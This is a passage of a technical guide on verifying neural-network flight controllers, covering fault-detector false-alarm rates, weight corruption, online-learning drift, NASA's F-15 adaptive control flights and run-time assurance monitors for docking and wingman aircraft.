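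This is a good result for the most common error of the first network. It is weaker evidence that the detector can cover the gaps the team found in its training data, such as desert surroundings and very wide runways, because a cut-out with no runway differs from the training images far more than an unusual runway does. The precision also depends on the mix of images in the test. The team chose the threshold with the highest product of precision and recall on these images, so new images would probably give slightly worse figures. The familiar images that the detector rejected showed runways very close, very far away or hard to see, which are still valid inputs for a landing aircraft.

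A later paper on such monitors, *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025), describes a network that estimates an aircraft's position from runway images and presents it as a step towards certification.

### Results from control tasks

The most detailed recent evidence on controllers comes from simulated tasks. In their first benchmark, Mittag and colleagues trained a network to land a simple simulated spacecraft. They fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights and tested them on nine faults, with 20 flights per fault. They set each threshold so that the detector flagged 95% of the time steps after the fault began, then counted how often it also flagged the same steps in fault-free flights. A detector that flagged steps at random would raise these false alarms about 95% of the time.

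The best detector on average, an ensemble that predicts the vehicle's next state, had a false-alarm rate of 37.8%. The average hides large differences between faults:

| Fault | Lowest false-alarm rate among the eight detectors |
|---|---|
| Noisy sensors | 0% |
| Readings that drop to zero | 0% |
| Sudden shift in all readings | 0.6% |
| Stronger response to every command | 17.0% |
| Response that strengthens gradually | 48.7% |
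| Stuck actuator | 50.9% |
| Stronger response to one command only | 76.4% |
| Delayed readings | 84.6% |

Faults that produce strange readings were easy to detect, but delayed readings were hard to detect because each one is a normal reading from a few steps earlier. A developer who tests a detector only with noisy or missing sensor data will report excellent results but will learn little about the faults that change how the vehicle responds.

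A second study, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), compared fifteen detectors on six tasks, including walking robots and a video game, with ten separately trained controllers for each task. The lowest average false-alarm rate was 12.8%, but the improvement on 37.8% is partly due to an easier test. The main comparison used only the four faults that the team could grade consistently in all six tasks. It left out delayed readings and the change that affects one command.

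The best detector compares how well one model predicts the next state with how well another reconstructs the previous one. The team found the forward prediction alone about as good, so they recommend that simpler version. The gains came from including the command, averaging the score over 20 steps and comparing it with normal values at the same point in a run.

A detector's score often changes during a flight, even when nothing is wrong. Eight of the fifteen detectors seemed to find a fault in runs that had none, because late steps scored differently from early ones. If a developer compares scores before and after a fault in the same flight, the difference may reflect the phase of flight rather than the fault. A fair test compares the faulty flight with a healthy one at the same point in the flight.

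*DEEDEE* (Aljaafari, Torr and colleagues, 2025) reports that a detector using two simple statistics, an average over the run and a measure of similarity to the training data, matched or beat more complicated detectors on standard tests with about one six-hundredth of the computation. This would suit a small flight computer, but a monitor in flight can't wait for the end of a run to compute the average.

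### Why most alarms can be false

Even a detector with much better figures can produce mostly false alarms if unfamiliar conditions are rare. Suppose 1 step in 10,000 is unfamiliar, and the detector catches 95% of such steps while raising false alarms on 1% of the others. In a million steps:

unfamiliar steps: 100, of which the detector catches 95

familiar steps: 999,900, of which 9,999 raise a false alarm

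share of alarms that are right = 95 ÷ (95 + 9,999) ≈ 0.9%

At 50 steps a second, a million steps take about five and a half hours, and the monitor would raise a false alarm every two seconds on average. Nobody could fly with that many false alarms, and a system that handed over control at each alarm would hardly ever use the network. If the false-alarm rate were 12.8%, the best average in the second study, fewer than one alarm in 1,000 would be correct.

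For half the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.0095%, which still means a false alarm every three and a half minutes. The developer also needs a lot of normal flight data to show that a detector achieves this rate, because 10,000 familiar steps would contain about one false alarm, which is too few to measure the rate.

Reviewers should be careful with precision figures from balanced tests, because precision depends on the mix of familiar and unfamiliar steps. If half the steps in a test are unfamiliar, this same detector's precision is 0.95 ÷ (0.95 + 0.01), or about 99%.

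### Alarms over successive steps

Real faults usually last for many steps, so engineers can wait for several consecutive alarms before acting. If each step had an independent 1% chance of a false alarm, the chance of three in a row would be 0.01³, or one in a million. At 50 steps a second, requiring three in a row would reduce false alarms from one every two seconds to about one every five and a half hours.

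But successive readings in flight are nearly the same. If a false alarm has a 90% chance of continuing at the next step, the chance of three in a row is 0.01 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81%, hardly better than the original 1%. Balduzzi and colleagues point out that a network's errors may persist because the conditions are difficult, or vanish in the next image because they come from a quirk of the network. They therefore estimated how long errors remain correlated:

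correlation time = 1 + 2 × (sum of the correlations at 1, 2, 3 … steps apart)

If the correlation is 0.9 between neighbouring steps, 0.81 at two steps and so on, the correlations sum to 9 and the correlation time is 19 steps. An average over 190 steps is therefore only about as reliable as an average over 10 independent steps. Developers should measure the correlation time on long recordings of normal flight and count false alarms per hour, treating each continuous run of alarms as one.

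How long it is safe to wait before reacting depends on the aircraft. For the runway system, He and Schumann suggest rules that tolerate an implausible output for less than two seconds, or allow at most three such events in 20 seconds. Their aircraft taxis at less than 5 metres per second, so it moves less than 10 metres in two seconds. The unstable aircraft described earlier went from an error of 1 degree to 13 degrees in 30 readings. At 50 readings a second that takes 0.6 seconds, so a two-second rule would be too slow.

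A detector can rank faulty steps well and still respond late. In the spacecraft landings, the ensemble that predicted the next state had the best average ranking, but its average delay was 272 steps out of a possible 334. Mittag and colleagues had set its alarm threshold at the highest score seen in normal validation flights, which keeps false alarms rare, but many faults score below it. The ensemble never raised an alarm for the change that affected only one command. A detector based on recent averages and variations ranked the steps less accurately but had an average delay of only 49 steps. Reviewers should therefore ask for both the false-alarm rate and the delay at the threshold the developer intends to use in flight. The delay plus the time the backup needs to recover the aircraft must be shorter than the time the aircraft takes to leave its safe limits.

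### When a familiar input gets the wrong command

A network's command can be wrong even when the detector raises no alarm. The earlier network with too little gain near its target made its mistake in the middle of the training data, where the distance from known examples is smallest. Networks trained on mislabelled examples can all give the same wrong command. *Science of Safe AI* attributes the underlying problem to a lack of ground truth during operation. The correct command is not available on board for comparison, because if it were, the network would not be needed.

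A distance detector would also raise an alarm for an error twice as large as any in training, even though a network that has learned a constant gain may still give the right command. An alarm therefore indicates that the test evidence may not apply, rather than that the controller has failed.

A changed vehicle is the hardest case for detectors that check only inputs. For example, the unstable aircraft with a gain of 0.5 normally reduces a pitch error of 2 degrees to 1.4. If damage leaves the elevator with 30% of its effect, the error grows to 2.1 degrees. Both 2 and 2.1 degrees are familiar inputs, but a transition detector would predict 1.4 and find a difference of 0.7 degrees at the first reading.

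If the damage occurs while the aircraft is almost steady, with an error of 0.1 degrees, the difference is only 0.035 degrees, which sensor noise could easily hide. The detector may have to wait for a gust or a manoeuvre, just when the controller needs the missing elevator power. A gradual change is even harder to detect. When the simulated spacecraft's response strengthened over 200 steps, the detector that ranked those steps best took an average of 326 of the 334 available steps to raise an alarm.

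## Checking that learned behaviour lasts

A controller can pass every test at delivery and still behave differently an hour into its first flight or a year later. Reviewers need to check for four causes of change.

| What changes | Example | Main checks |
|---|---|---|
| The stored weights of a fixed network | Radiation flips a bit, or a mechanic loads last year's file | Checksums, known-answer tests, deliberate corruption |
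| The internal state of a recurrent network | A stored value creeps upwards on a long flight | Reset tests, long-duration runs |
| The vehicle | A satellite gets lighter as it burns propellant | Tests at several ages, trends in service |
| The weights of an online-learning network | Learning to land spoils the gain in cruise | Return tests, limits on learning |

### Corrupted weights and faulty loads

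Flight computers commonly store a weight as 32 bits, and the damage from one wrong bit depends on its position. If the toy autopilot's gain is 0.5, flipping the least significant bit gives 0.50000006, which makes no difference. Flipping the sign bit gives −0.5, so the controller pushes the nose the wrong way and the pitch error grows by half at each reading. Flipping the top bit of the exponent gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸.

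In space, energetic particles flip bits in the memory that stores a network's weights, and nobody can replace that memory. If each bit flips once in ten million days on average, a network with 180 32-bit weights, or 5,760 bits, would have about one flip every five years. A network with a million weights would have about three a day.

The usual protection against corrupted weights is a checksum, a number that the computer calculates from all the weights and compares with a stored value. If the numbers differ, the computer reloads the weights from a protected copy. A good 32-bit checksum misses random corruption about once in 4.3 billion cases. Error-correcting memory can also repair single flipped bits as they occur.

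Checking once a second would catch a flipped sign bit too late. With the bit flipped, an error of 0.1 degrees grows past 10 degrees after 12 readings, or about a quarter of a second at 50 readings a second.

A checksum stored with the weights can't detect an intact but outdated file. The computer should compare the file's version with the approved one and run a known-answer test, in which it feeds the network a few stored inputs and compares its commands with stored answers. Mackall and colleagues ask for a check when the weights are loaded, but a spacecraft also needs checks during operation.

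For a small network, developers can simulate flipping each bit of the stored weights in turn. This takes 5,760 runs for 180 weights of 32 bits each, while testing every pair of flips would take about 16.6 million. The reviewer should ask which flips destabilise the vehicle and whether the protection reacts in time. Radiation can also disturb a calculation without changing the stored weights. A network without memory gives one bad command and recovers, but a recurrent network may carry the error into later commands.

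### Internal state, resets and long runs

A recurrent network feeds some of its own results back as inputs at the next reading. This lets it infer, for example, that the elevator has become weaker. The feedback also means the same sensor readings can produce different commands, even though the weights never change.

Suppose the network keeps one internal value h and updates it by

new h = 0.98 × h + input

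If two copies of the network receive the same inputs but start with different values of h, the difference shrinks by 2% at each reading. It falls below 1% of its original size after 228 readings, or 4.6 seconds. A reset test measures how long the copies take to agree in the closed loop. The developer restarts the network at many points in simulated flights, including during turns and gusts, and compares its commands with those of a copy that kept running. If the commands take 4.6 seconds to agree, something else may have to fly the aircraft for that long after a restart.

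If training had produced a factor of 1.0001 instead of 0.98, an initial value of h would grow by about 10% over a 20-second training flight, which is easy to miss. Over an hour, it would grow by a factor of 66 million. Long-duration runs should therefore last longer than the longest period between restarts in service and include hours of quiet flight as well as manoeuvres. The developer should record the range of every internal value during these runs and compare it with the range in training. A value outside the training range means the network is operating in unfamiliar conditions, even if every sensor reading looks normal.

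### A fixed network on a changing vehicle

A satellite that starts at 1,000 kilograms and burns 400 kilograms of propellant then accelerates 1.67 times as much under the same thrust. In the toy loop, a controller with a gain of 1.3 multiplies the error by −0.3 at each reading when the satellite is new. Near the end of the satellite's life, it multiplies the error by −1.17, so the error grows and the loop is unstable. Wear can have similar effects. Gupta, Guenther and colleagues, who worked on NASA's F-15 programme, mention that gyros, valves and reaction-wheel bearings may deteriorate on long missions.

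Developers should test the controller on models of the vehicle at the start, middle and end of its service life, with plausible combinations of wear. In service, operators can repeat a standard manoeuvre and estimate how strongly the vehicle responds. If a stability proof covers elevator effects between 0.5 and 1.5, and the measured effect starts at 1 and rises by 0.02 every 1,000 hours, the aircraft leaves the proven range after 25,000 hours. An alert at 1.3 would come 10,000 hours earlier. Averaging over many flights can reveal a trend too slow for a single-flight detector to catch.

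### How an online learner forgets

In the flap example, learning to land correctly also raised the network's gain in cruise by 50%. Researchers call it catastrophic forgetting when new learning destroys most of an earlier skill. The algorithm reduced the error on the data it received, as designed, but none of those data came from cruise.

Some algorithms discard old data deliberately. Recursive least squares fits a model to a stream of measurements and multiplies the influence of each one by a forgetting factor every time a new one arrives. With a factor of 0.99,

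effective memory = 1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.99) = 100 samples

With a forgetting factor of 0.99, the model has an effective memory of about 100 samples, or 2 seconds at 50 samples a second. A measurement that is 10 seconds old is 500 samples back and has 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its original weight. An hour of cruise therefore has almost no influence on the model ten seconds into an approach.

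A factor of 0.999 extends the memory to 20 seconds, and a 10-second-old measurement keeps 61% of its weight. The longer memory also filters out more noise. In a simple average of readings with independent noise, about 2% of a single reading's noise remains, compared with about 7% for the shorter memory. But after damage, data from the healthy aircraft take ten times as long to lose their influence.

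During quiet flight, the algorithm keeps discounting its old data while the new data contain little information, so it becomes more and more sensitive to the next measurement. With a discount factor of 0.99 and no useful data for ten seconds, its sensitivity can grow about 150 times. A single gust may then make the model very inaccurate. Reviewers should ask whether the software limits this growth.

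A return test is needed to detect forgetting. The controller learns in cruise, then in landing configuration, and then returns to cruise with learning switched off. Any drop from its earlier cruise performance is forgetting. Repeating the return to cruise with learning switched on shows how long the controller takes to recover and whether it stays safe in the meantime.

Continual learning is the study of how to learn new tasks without losing old ones. One common method, rehearsal, mixes stored examples with new ones. If the flap network rehearses one cruise example while it learns to land, the only exact solution is w = 0.5 and v = −0.2, which is right in both conditions. Another method penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. Here it would keep w near 0.5, so training would mostly change v.

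Both methods assume that what the controller learned earlier is still correct. If damage halves the elevator's effect, the stored cruise examples still teach the gain that suited the undamaged aircraft. The controller may then need to forget what it learned from them, so reviewers should ask what triggers the deletion of stored examples as well as what protects them.

### Drift, noise and the cost of excitation

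Learning can also go wrong while conditions stay the same. *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control of Complex Autonomous Systems* (Nguyen, 2018) illustrates parameter drift, in which a bounded disturbance makes a learned parameter grow without limit while the control signal stays bounded.

Suppose the toy autopilot raises its gain whenever it measures an error:

new gain = gain + 0.001 × (measured error)²

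Sensor noise keeps the gain rising even after the error is gone, when it is meant to stop. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.1 degrees, the squared measurement averages at least 0.01, even in still air. At 50 readings a second, the gain climbs by at least 1.8 an hour. Starting from 0.5, it passes 2, the limit of stability, within 50 minutes.

Designers can use a dead zone, which ignores errors below a threshold. They can also set hard limits on the parameter, or add damping that pulls it back. Nguyen notes that limits and damping make the controller more robust but worse at following commands.

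Learning can also stall once control is good, because the algorithm starts fitting sensor noise, as Jacklin and colleagues warned. Numbers make the effect clearer. Say the algorithm estimates the elevator's effect from noisy readings of elevator movement, and the true effect is 1. With plenty of data,

estimate = movement² ÷ (movement² + noise²)

where both squares are averages. If the elevator typically moves 0.01 degrees in calm air and the noise is 0.05 degrees, the estimate is 0.04. A controller that sets its gain to 1 divided by the estimate would choose about 26, and the next disturbance would grow 25-fold at each reading.

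The standard remedy is persistent excitation, an added signal that keeps the controls moving enough, and in enough different combinations, for every parameter to be estimated. A sine wave with an amplitude of 0.1 degrees raises the estimate to 0.67, and one of 0.5 degrees raises it to 0.98. The larger wave also moves the nose by up to half a degree at every reading for as long as learning continues. Jacklin describes this effect as poorer steady-state performance, and gives disabling learning when the error is low as an alternative. The aircraft then flies more smoothly, but the controller can miss a change that produces only small errors.

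### How quickly the learning converges

After an aircraft is damaged, an algorithm has only a few seconds to learn, and whether it succeeds depends on the data as well as the computer. Tiwari's *Bounded Verification of Adaptive Flight Control Systems* describes a case in which recursive least squares never converges. Every input makes the true output zero, and the algorithm's initial estimate also predicts zero. Because the prediction error is always zero, the algorithm never corrects its parameters, even though they are entirely wrong.

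Adding random fluctuations of 0.1% helped, but an error of about 10% remained after 10,000 updates, which take more than three minutes at 50 updates a second. Tiwari found almost the same unfavourable inputs in a simulated adaptive flight controller. Multiplying the data by a large constant sped up learning, so a reviewer should check the scaling of the data as well as the algorithm.

Recent flights on a Cessna Citation II business jet give more realistic learning times. Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe tests of a controller that started each trial with no model of the aircraft. It learned a local linear model and a quadratic estimate of future cost, both much simpler than a deep network. The team excited the controls with a series of steps or pulses and a small sine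 wave. Learning the model took 20 to 25 seconds, and in the first successful trial the controller then trained for another 40 seconds.

The team marked five of 21 trials as failing its specifications. In two of these, the algorithm had learned model parameters with the wrong sign. All five were among the ten trials in which the controller learned first and then flew with fixed parameters. All 11 trials with continuous learning met the specifications, including flights with the landing gear down and with flaps at 15 and 40 degrees, though control was slightly oscillatory at 40 degrees.

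This is encouraging evidence for continuous learning, but it doesn't prove that continuous learning is safer. The continuous trials came last, after the team had improved the test signals and the learning periods. Computer-generated commands replaced the pilot's, and the controller handled only one axis at a time. The team also reset all the parameters after each trial, so the flights didn't test whether the controller would retain what it had learned about one configuration after learning another.

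### NASA's F-15 programme

The research F-15 discussed earlier was part of NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System programme, which tested neural flight control with a pilot on board. In the first version, the pre-trained network supplied the healthy aircraft's coefficients to an online-learning network. The online-learning network used these and estimates from flight measurements to learn the changes after a failure.

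The second version, flown in 2006, did not try to identify what had failed. A conventional controller compared the aircraft's response with that of an ideal model, and three small networks adjusted its commands in pitch, roll and yaw. Each network was a weighted sum of signals, with 23 weights in all. Eighty times a second, each weight changed by

−G × (error × input + L × error × weight) × 0.0125

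where G is the learning gain and L provides damping. Each network ignored errors inside a dead zone, which engineers had set at 120% of the errors seen in moderately aggressive simulated manoeuvres. They also limited the size of each weight.

In *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*, Bomben, Smolka and colleagues describe a "floating limiter" that restricted the networks' output. The output could change freely inside a moving window, which slowly followed it. This allowed the large, gradual correction that a jammed surface needs. A rapid change reached the edge of the window and, if it persisted, disconnected the research system. Crossing a fixed outer boundary disconnected the system at once.

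Another tool, described by Gupta and Schumann in *A Tool for Verification and Validation of Neural Network Based Adaptive Controllers*, estimated how far to trust the networks by calculating a 95% error band around their output. It used the history of the training data and the weights. In simulations, a stuck control surface widened the band, and a failure near the limit of stability produced a very wide band and large waves in the output. When Gupta, Guenther and colleagues simulated a canard failure, the band widened and then narrowed as the network adapted. A narrow band is evidence that the learning has settled, but it can settle on weights that make the aircraft unpleasant or dangerous to fly.

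The team simulated two kinds of failure in flight. For the first, they changed how the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wing, responded to the angle of attack, which made the aircraft less stable. For the second, they froze the left stabilator, half of the movable horizontal tail, at its normal position or 2 or 4 degrees away from it. Pulling the stick back then produced more roll than pitch.

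Two pilots rated the aircraft on the Cooper-Harper scale, from 1 (excellent) to 10 (loss of control). They also rated its tendency to pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response sustain each other, on a scale where 1 means no tendency. The table gives their ratings for holding a precise position in formation with the stabilator frozen, from Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007), *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*.

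| Offset of frozen stabilator | Pilot | Handling, networks off | Handling, networks on | Oscillation, off | Oscillation, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | A | 5, later 3 | 3 | 4, later 3 | 4, improving to 3 |
| 0° | B | 4 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 4 | 2 pitch, 4 roll |
| −2° | A | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| −2° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 7 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 5 roll |
| −4° | A | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| −4° | B | 3 | 4 pitch, 4 roll | 2 | 2 pitch, 2 roll |

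The networks gave no consistent improvement. Pilot A found the aircraft less sluggish with the 2-degree failure, and the measurements support this. Adaptation cut the unwanted roll from pitch commands by about 30% near the aircraft's natural frequency. But Pilot B had roll oscillations in two of his three flights with the networks on.

Pilot A's ratings for the first failure show why a measure of the networks' learning should account for the pilot's own. A fault in a control channel ended the first flight before he could try the networks. When he repeated the failure without them on a later flight, his rating had already improved from 5 to 3. Bomben and colleagues compare the first rating with the later one with the networks on, and credit the networks with a marked improvement. But his later rating with the networks off was just as good, so the pilot's own learning is the better explanation.

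Results with the canard failure were better. In formation flight, the networks returned pilot A's ratings to those of the healthy aircraft and improved pilot B's rating for precise tracking from 4 to 2. During 3g turns behind a target aircraft, results were mixed for both failures. Training the networks with pitch manoeuvres before the task improved pilot A's rating for reaching the target from 4 to 3 with the 4-degree stabilator failure, but worsened it from 3 to 5 with the 2-degree one.

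To find out why the aircraft oscillated in roll, Bosworth and Williams-Hayes took the weights from the end of each flight, held them fixed in a linear model and changed one at a time. In pilot B's flight with the 2-degree failure, a weight of 0.33 carried roll commands into the pitch axis. This reduced unwanted pitching but distorted the roll response. Setting the weight to zero restored a normal roll response but brought back the unwanted pitching.

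Changing a weight in the roll network from −0.15 to its limit of −0.5 also restored the response, with no apparent drawback. The algorithm never made that change because a dead zone stopped the networks from learning from small errors, and the roll errors stayed inside it even while the aircraft was oscillating.

The way the pilots flew also affected what the networks learned. Without adaptation, the aircraft responded almost identically to small stick movements in all three stabilator failures, yet the learned weights varied from flight to flight. Pilots had unconsciously begun to move the stick diagonally to counter the roll, which links the pitch and roll signals and makes their effects harder to separate. Tests of an online learner therefore need several pilots and flying styles, with the learned weights recorded each time. Engineers can analyse each recorded set as an ordinary fixed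 controller, but the result applies only to the moment when the weights were recorded.

### What formal analysis has proved

Tiwari analysed a mathematical model from the same family as the F-15's second controller. For one axis, let x be the difference between the desired and actual rotation rates, s the running total of x over time, and δ the error left after the network tries to cancel the effect of damage. With fixed gains Kp and Ki,

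rate of change of x = −Kp × x − Ki × s + δ

rate of change of s = x

A proof needs a quantity that keeps falling while the error is large. One choice is V = x² + Ki × s², which gives

rate of change of V = −2 × Kp × x² + 2 × x × δ

If δ lies between −1 and 1 but x lies outside that range, V falls at a rate of at least 2 × (Kp − 1). For the yaw axis, Kp is 2.83, so V falls at a rate of at least about 3.7. Since V can't be negative, x can't stay outside that range forever.

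Tiwari had a program search for such a quantity, V, and a reviewer can check the result by hand. The paper gives a multiplier of 10 for s², but its stated gains make Ki 12.25, 6.25 and 4 on the three axes. With any multiplier other than Ki, an extra term can make V rise. The conclusion still holds because every axis has a correct multiplier, but a certification file would need the proof for the gains used in flight.

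The result also assumes that the network's remaining error is small, which is what the learning is supposed to achieve, and the proof never uses the learning rule. The result doesn't limit how long x takes to enter the range, and x may leave it again. A further analysis includes the learning rule, but it proves stability only when the damage and the network's input functions stay constant. Tiwari admits that the assumption about the input functions is strong. In flight, they change whenever the aircraft manoeuvres.

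Nguyen wrote in 2018 that no formal method could verify that learning reaches the correct parameters within a given time. Standard stability theory also doesn't measure how close an adaptive system is to instability, and a higher learning gain can reduce the delay such a system tolerates.

### Freezing, bounding or permitting learning

*Verification of Adaptive Systems* (Wilkinson, Lynch and colleagues, 2016), an FAA-sponsored study, explains that safety assurance depends on engineers being able to specify, predict and verify correct behaviour before operation. Freezing the weights fits this principle best. The evidence remains valid as long as the weights, the vehicle and the operating conditions stay within what the team tested. However, a frozen controller can't learn to handle damage that nobody anticipated.

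Bounding the weights is a compromise. In the toy loop, suppose the elevator's effect stays between 0.5 and 1.5 and the software keeps the learned gain between 0.3 and 1.2. Their product lies between 0.15 and 1.8, so the error shrinks by at least 15% with each reading, whatever the algorithm learns.

With several variables, it isn't enough to show that each permitted setting is stable. Consider two settings for a system with errors x and y:

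setting A: new x = 0.5x + 2y, new y = 0.5y

setting B: new x = 0.5x, new y = 2x + 0.5y

Either setting alone eventually brings both errors to zero. But if learning alternates between the two settings, starting with B, errors of (1, 0) become (0.5, 2), (4.25, 1), (2.1, 9) and then (19, 4.5). A proof for bounded learning must therefore cover how fast the weights can change as well as what values they can reach. Bounds can also block useful learning. In the F-15, one pitch weight reached its limit, which may have limited the improvement in pitch.

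Permitting unrestricted learning requires evidence that the algorithm will converge quickly enough on any data the flight provides. Neither the F-15 flights nor the available proofs provide that evidence. Nguyen warns that incorrect learning is worse than none, and learning puts a healthy aircraft at considerable risk for little benefit. The strongest case for learning in flight is after a confirmed failure that the fixed controller can't handle, with limits on both the size of the weights and how fast they change. Even then, reviewers need tests of what happens after a false failure report, because it would start the learning on a healthy aircraft.

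### What to test again after retraining

Retraining on the ground produces a new controller, even if the developer added only a few examples. The requirements, hazard analysis and tests of unchanged code can usually stand, provided that the operating domain and the controller's role haven't changed. The developer has to repeat the work that depends on the weights or the data:

- the coverage and label checks on the changed data, with a fresh independent test set if the old one guided the retraining
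- the closed-loop tests, including equilibria, delays, faults and the worst starting states
- every formal proof, and the full count of random runs behind any statistical claim
- the tests outside the training distribution, and the thresholds of any detector that uses the network's outputs or internal values
- the reset and long-duration tests, if the network is recurrent
- the checks on the flight computer, with new checksums and known answers

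The developer should also compare the old and new controllers under each condition. The developer should not fly an update that makes the controller much worse at handling a jammed elevator, even if it improves average performance.

This comparison should always include the cases that earlier controllers failed, because retraining can bring back a fault that an earlier version had fixed. The developer should also keep the previous weights ready to reload, and test switching back to them. On a spacecraft, the tests should include an upload that stops partway, leaving a mix of new and old weights.

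## Limiting a neural controller in flight

Even thorough testing can't show how a network will behave in every condition. Run-time assurance limits the danger by having an independent monitor check the network's commands in flight and override any that would break a safety limit.

The same kind of protection works whether the main controller is a person or a program, which is why the tutorial *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) opens with the rescue of a student F-16 pilot. In May 2016, the pilot lost consciousness in a turn at nearly 9g, and the aircraft dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 feet in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Kerianne Hobbs is also first author of the wingman analysis mentioned earlier and of two later papers on spacecraft.

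A run-time assurance system has four parts:

- the neural controller, which produces the desired command
- the monitor, which predicts whether the vehicle would stay safe under that command
- the backup controller, which is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional means
- the switching rule, which determines whose command reaches the actuators and when the network regains control

### The highest safe speed for a docking

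Take a spacecraft moving in a straight line towards another, with 10 metres to go and thrusters that can slow it by 0.05 m/s every second. From a speed v, it needs v/0.05 seconds to stop and travels at an average speed of v/2 while braking. The stopping distance is therefore v²/(2 × 0.05), which must not exceed 10 metres:

highest safe speed = √(2 × 0.05 × 10) = 1 m/s

At 5 metres the speed limit is 0.71 m/s. A spacecraft moving at 1 m/s there would still hit at 0.71 m/s even under full braking. The monitor therefore has to check whether the spacecraft can still stop, rather than whether it has already come too close.

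Delay lowers the limit because the spacecraft keeps moving before it starts to brake. If it coasts for τ seconds first, the condition becomes

v × τ + v² ÷ (2 × 0.05) ≤ distance to go

Sensor errors lower the limit too, since the true distance may be shorter than the reading and the true speed higher. The table adds one problem at a time, for a range reading of 10 metres.

| Problem added | Highest speed reading that is still safe |
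|---|---|
| None | 1.00 m/s |
| The true distance may be 0.5 m shorter | 0.97 m/s |
| Braking starts 2 seconds late | 0.88 m/s |
| The network thrusts forwards at 0.05 m/s² during the delay | 0.78 m/s |
| The true speed may be 0.05 m/s higher | 0.73 m/s |
| The brakes are 10% weaker than expected | 0.69 m/s |

Each of these problems is small, but together they reduce the permitted speed by almost a third. A reviewer should ask for a list like this, with the measurements behind each entry.

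### Replacing the command or adjusting it

A switching monitor passes the network's command through unchanged until the vehicle reaches the edge of the safe region, then switches to the backup controller. A filter changes the command by the smallest amount that keeps the vehicle safe.

In the docking example without errors or delay, the filter can use the spare distance, which is the distance to go minus the stopping distance:

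h = d − v² ÷ (2 × 0.05)

If the spacecraft accelerates forwards at u, then h changes at a rate of −v × (1 + u ÷ 0.05). The filter may let h shrink by at most a fixed fraction k of its current value each second, so it slows the approach gradually as the spare distance runs out. This gives a limit on the acceleration:

u ≤ 0.05 × (k × h ÷ v − 1)

Suppose k is 0.1 and the network commands full forward thrust, 0.05 m/s², at a distance of 10 metres.

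| Speed | Spare distance | Command after the filter | Command after the switching monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m/s | 9.1 m | +0.05 m/s² | +0.05 m/s² |
| 0.5 m/s | 7.5 m | +0.025 m/s² | +0.05 m/s² |
| 0.8 m/s | 3.6 m | −0.0275 m/s² | +0.05 m/s² |
| 1.0 m/s | 0 m | −0.05 m/s² | −0.05 m/s² |

The filter gives a smoother ride, but it intervenes at speeds where the switching monitor would not yet override the network. The minimum intervention that safety requires therefore depends on k, which an engineer chooses. With k = 1, the filter would not change the command until about 0.9 m/s. It would then have to brake harder and sooner after its first intervention, which leaves less margin for a computer that recalculates only at intervals.

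Filters can also handle several limits at once by searching for the command that satisfies all of them and is closest to the network's. Sometimes no command satisfies them all, so a filter still needs a backup.

### Checking safety without a formula

Few vehicles have a safe limit that can be written as a formula as simple as a square root. The tutorial by Hobbs and colleagues describes an alternative in which the computer simulates the backup manoeuvre from the vehicle's present state. The state counts as safe if the simulated vehicle stays within its limits and ends in a condition it can maintain, such as circling in clear airspace for an aeroplane.

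The simulation has to finish before its result is out of date. *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically* (Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu, 2025) gives the timing requirements for a monitor that checks a safety certificate during flight, whereas the docking study checked it beforehand. If the monitor reads the state every ε seconds and the vehicle needs h seconds to reach safety, each check must cover the next 2ε + h seconds and finish in less than ε seconds. The docking spacecraft takes 20 seconds to stop from 1 m/s, so a monitor that reads its state every half second must check the next 21 seconds in less than half a second.

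The method reduces computation by checking only the states that the vehicle could reach soon. With 100 grid points for each of six variables, checking the whole domain would take 10¹² points, while checking a single known path would take about 100. The reduction is smaller in practice because the exact path is unknown, so the monitor has to check a region around it. If the certificate fails over this region, it triggers a warning, and the vehicle then depends on its backup.

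### What the wingman analysis found

Hobbs and colleagues analyse the whole wingman arrangement before anyone builds it. In their hypothetical flight test, the wingman would be a modified F-16 or Learjet with a safety pilot on board. A filter prevents collisions and keeps the aircraft inside its permitted airspace. A second monitor hands control to the pilot if quantities such as angle of attack or airspeed leave a restricted range, and the pilot can take over at any time.

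The method, Systems Theoretic Process Analysis, looks for unsafe interactions as well as broken parts. Analysts draw every controller and every signal between them. For each signal, they ask what would happen if it were present in the wrong situation, absent when needed, too early or late, or too long or short. They then look for causes and write a requirement against each. Many of the results concern the monitor rather than the network:

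| Unsafe action | Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| The monitor's command leads towards a collision | A faulty position report | Compare reports with recent history and the aircraft's limits, and alert the pilot to unreasonable ones |
| The monitor's command has the wrong size | One unit sends feet per second and the next expects knots | Use the same units and format |
| The monitor's command arrives too late | The calculation overruns its time slot | Finish within part of the slot |
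| The monitor sends no command | No safe command exists | Alert the pilot |
| The monitor starts when the aircraft is already too close | Someone turned it off and on again in flight | Check the limits and warn the crew before restarting it |
| The network's command arrives early or late | Its clock has drifted from the others | Synchronise all units |

The units error is simple but serious. A speed command of 400 feet per second, read as 400 knots, becomes 675 feet per second.

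Hobbs and colleagues call the requirements early-stage, and some are not yet testable. For example, one requires the monitor to activate only when necessary, but the acceptable rates of missed dangers and false alarms are to be set later in the design. Many others rely on the safety pilot, who takes over if the control selector fails, watches for the lead aircraft's turbulent wake, which the filter does not cover, and compares the instruments with the view outside. A team that removes the pilot from the aircraft has to find another way to do each of these tasks.

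### Results from the spacecraft programme

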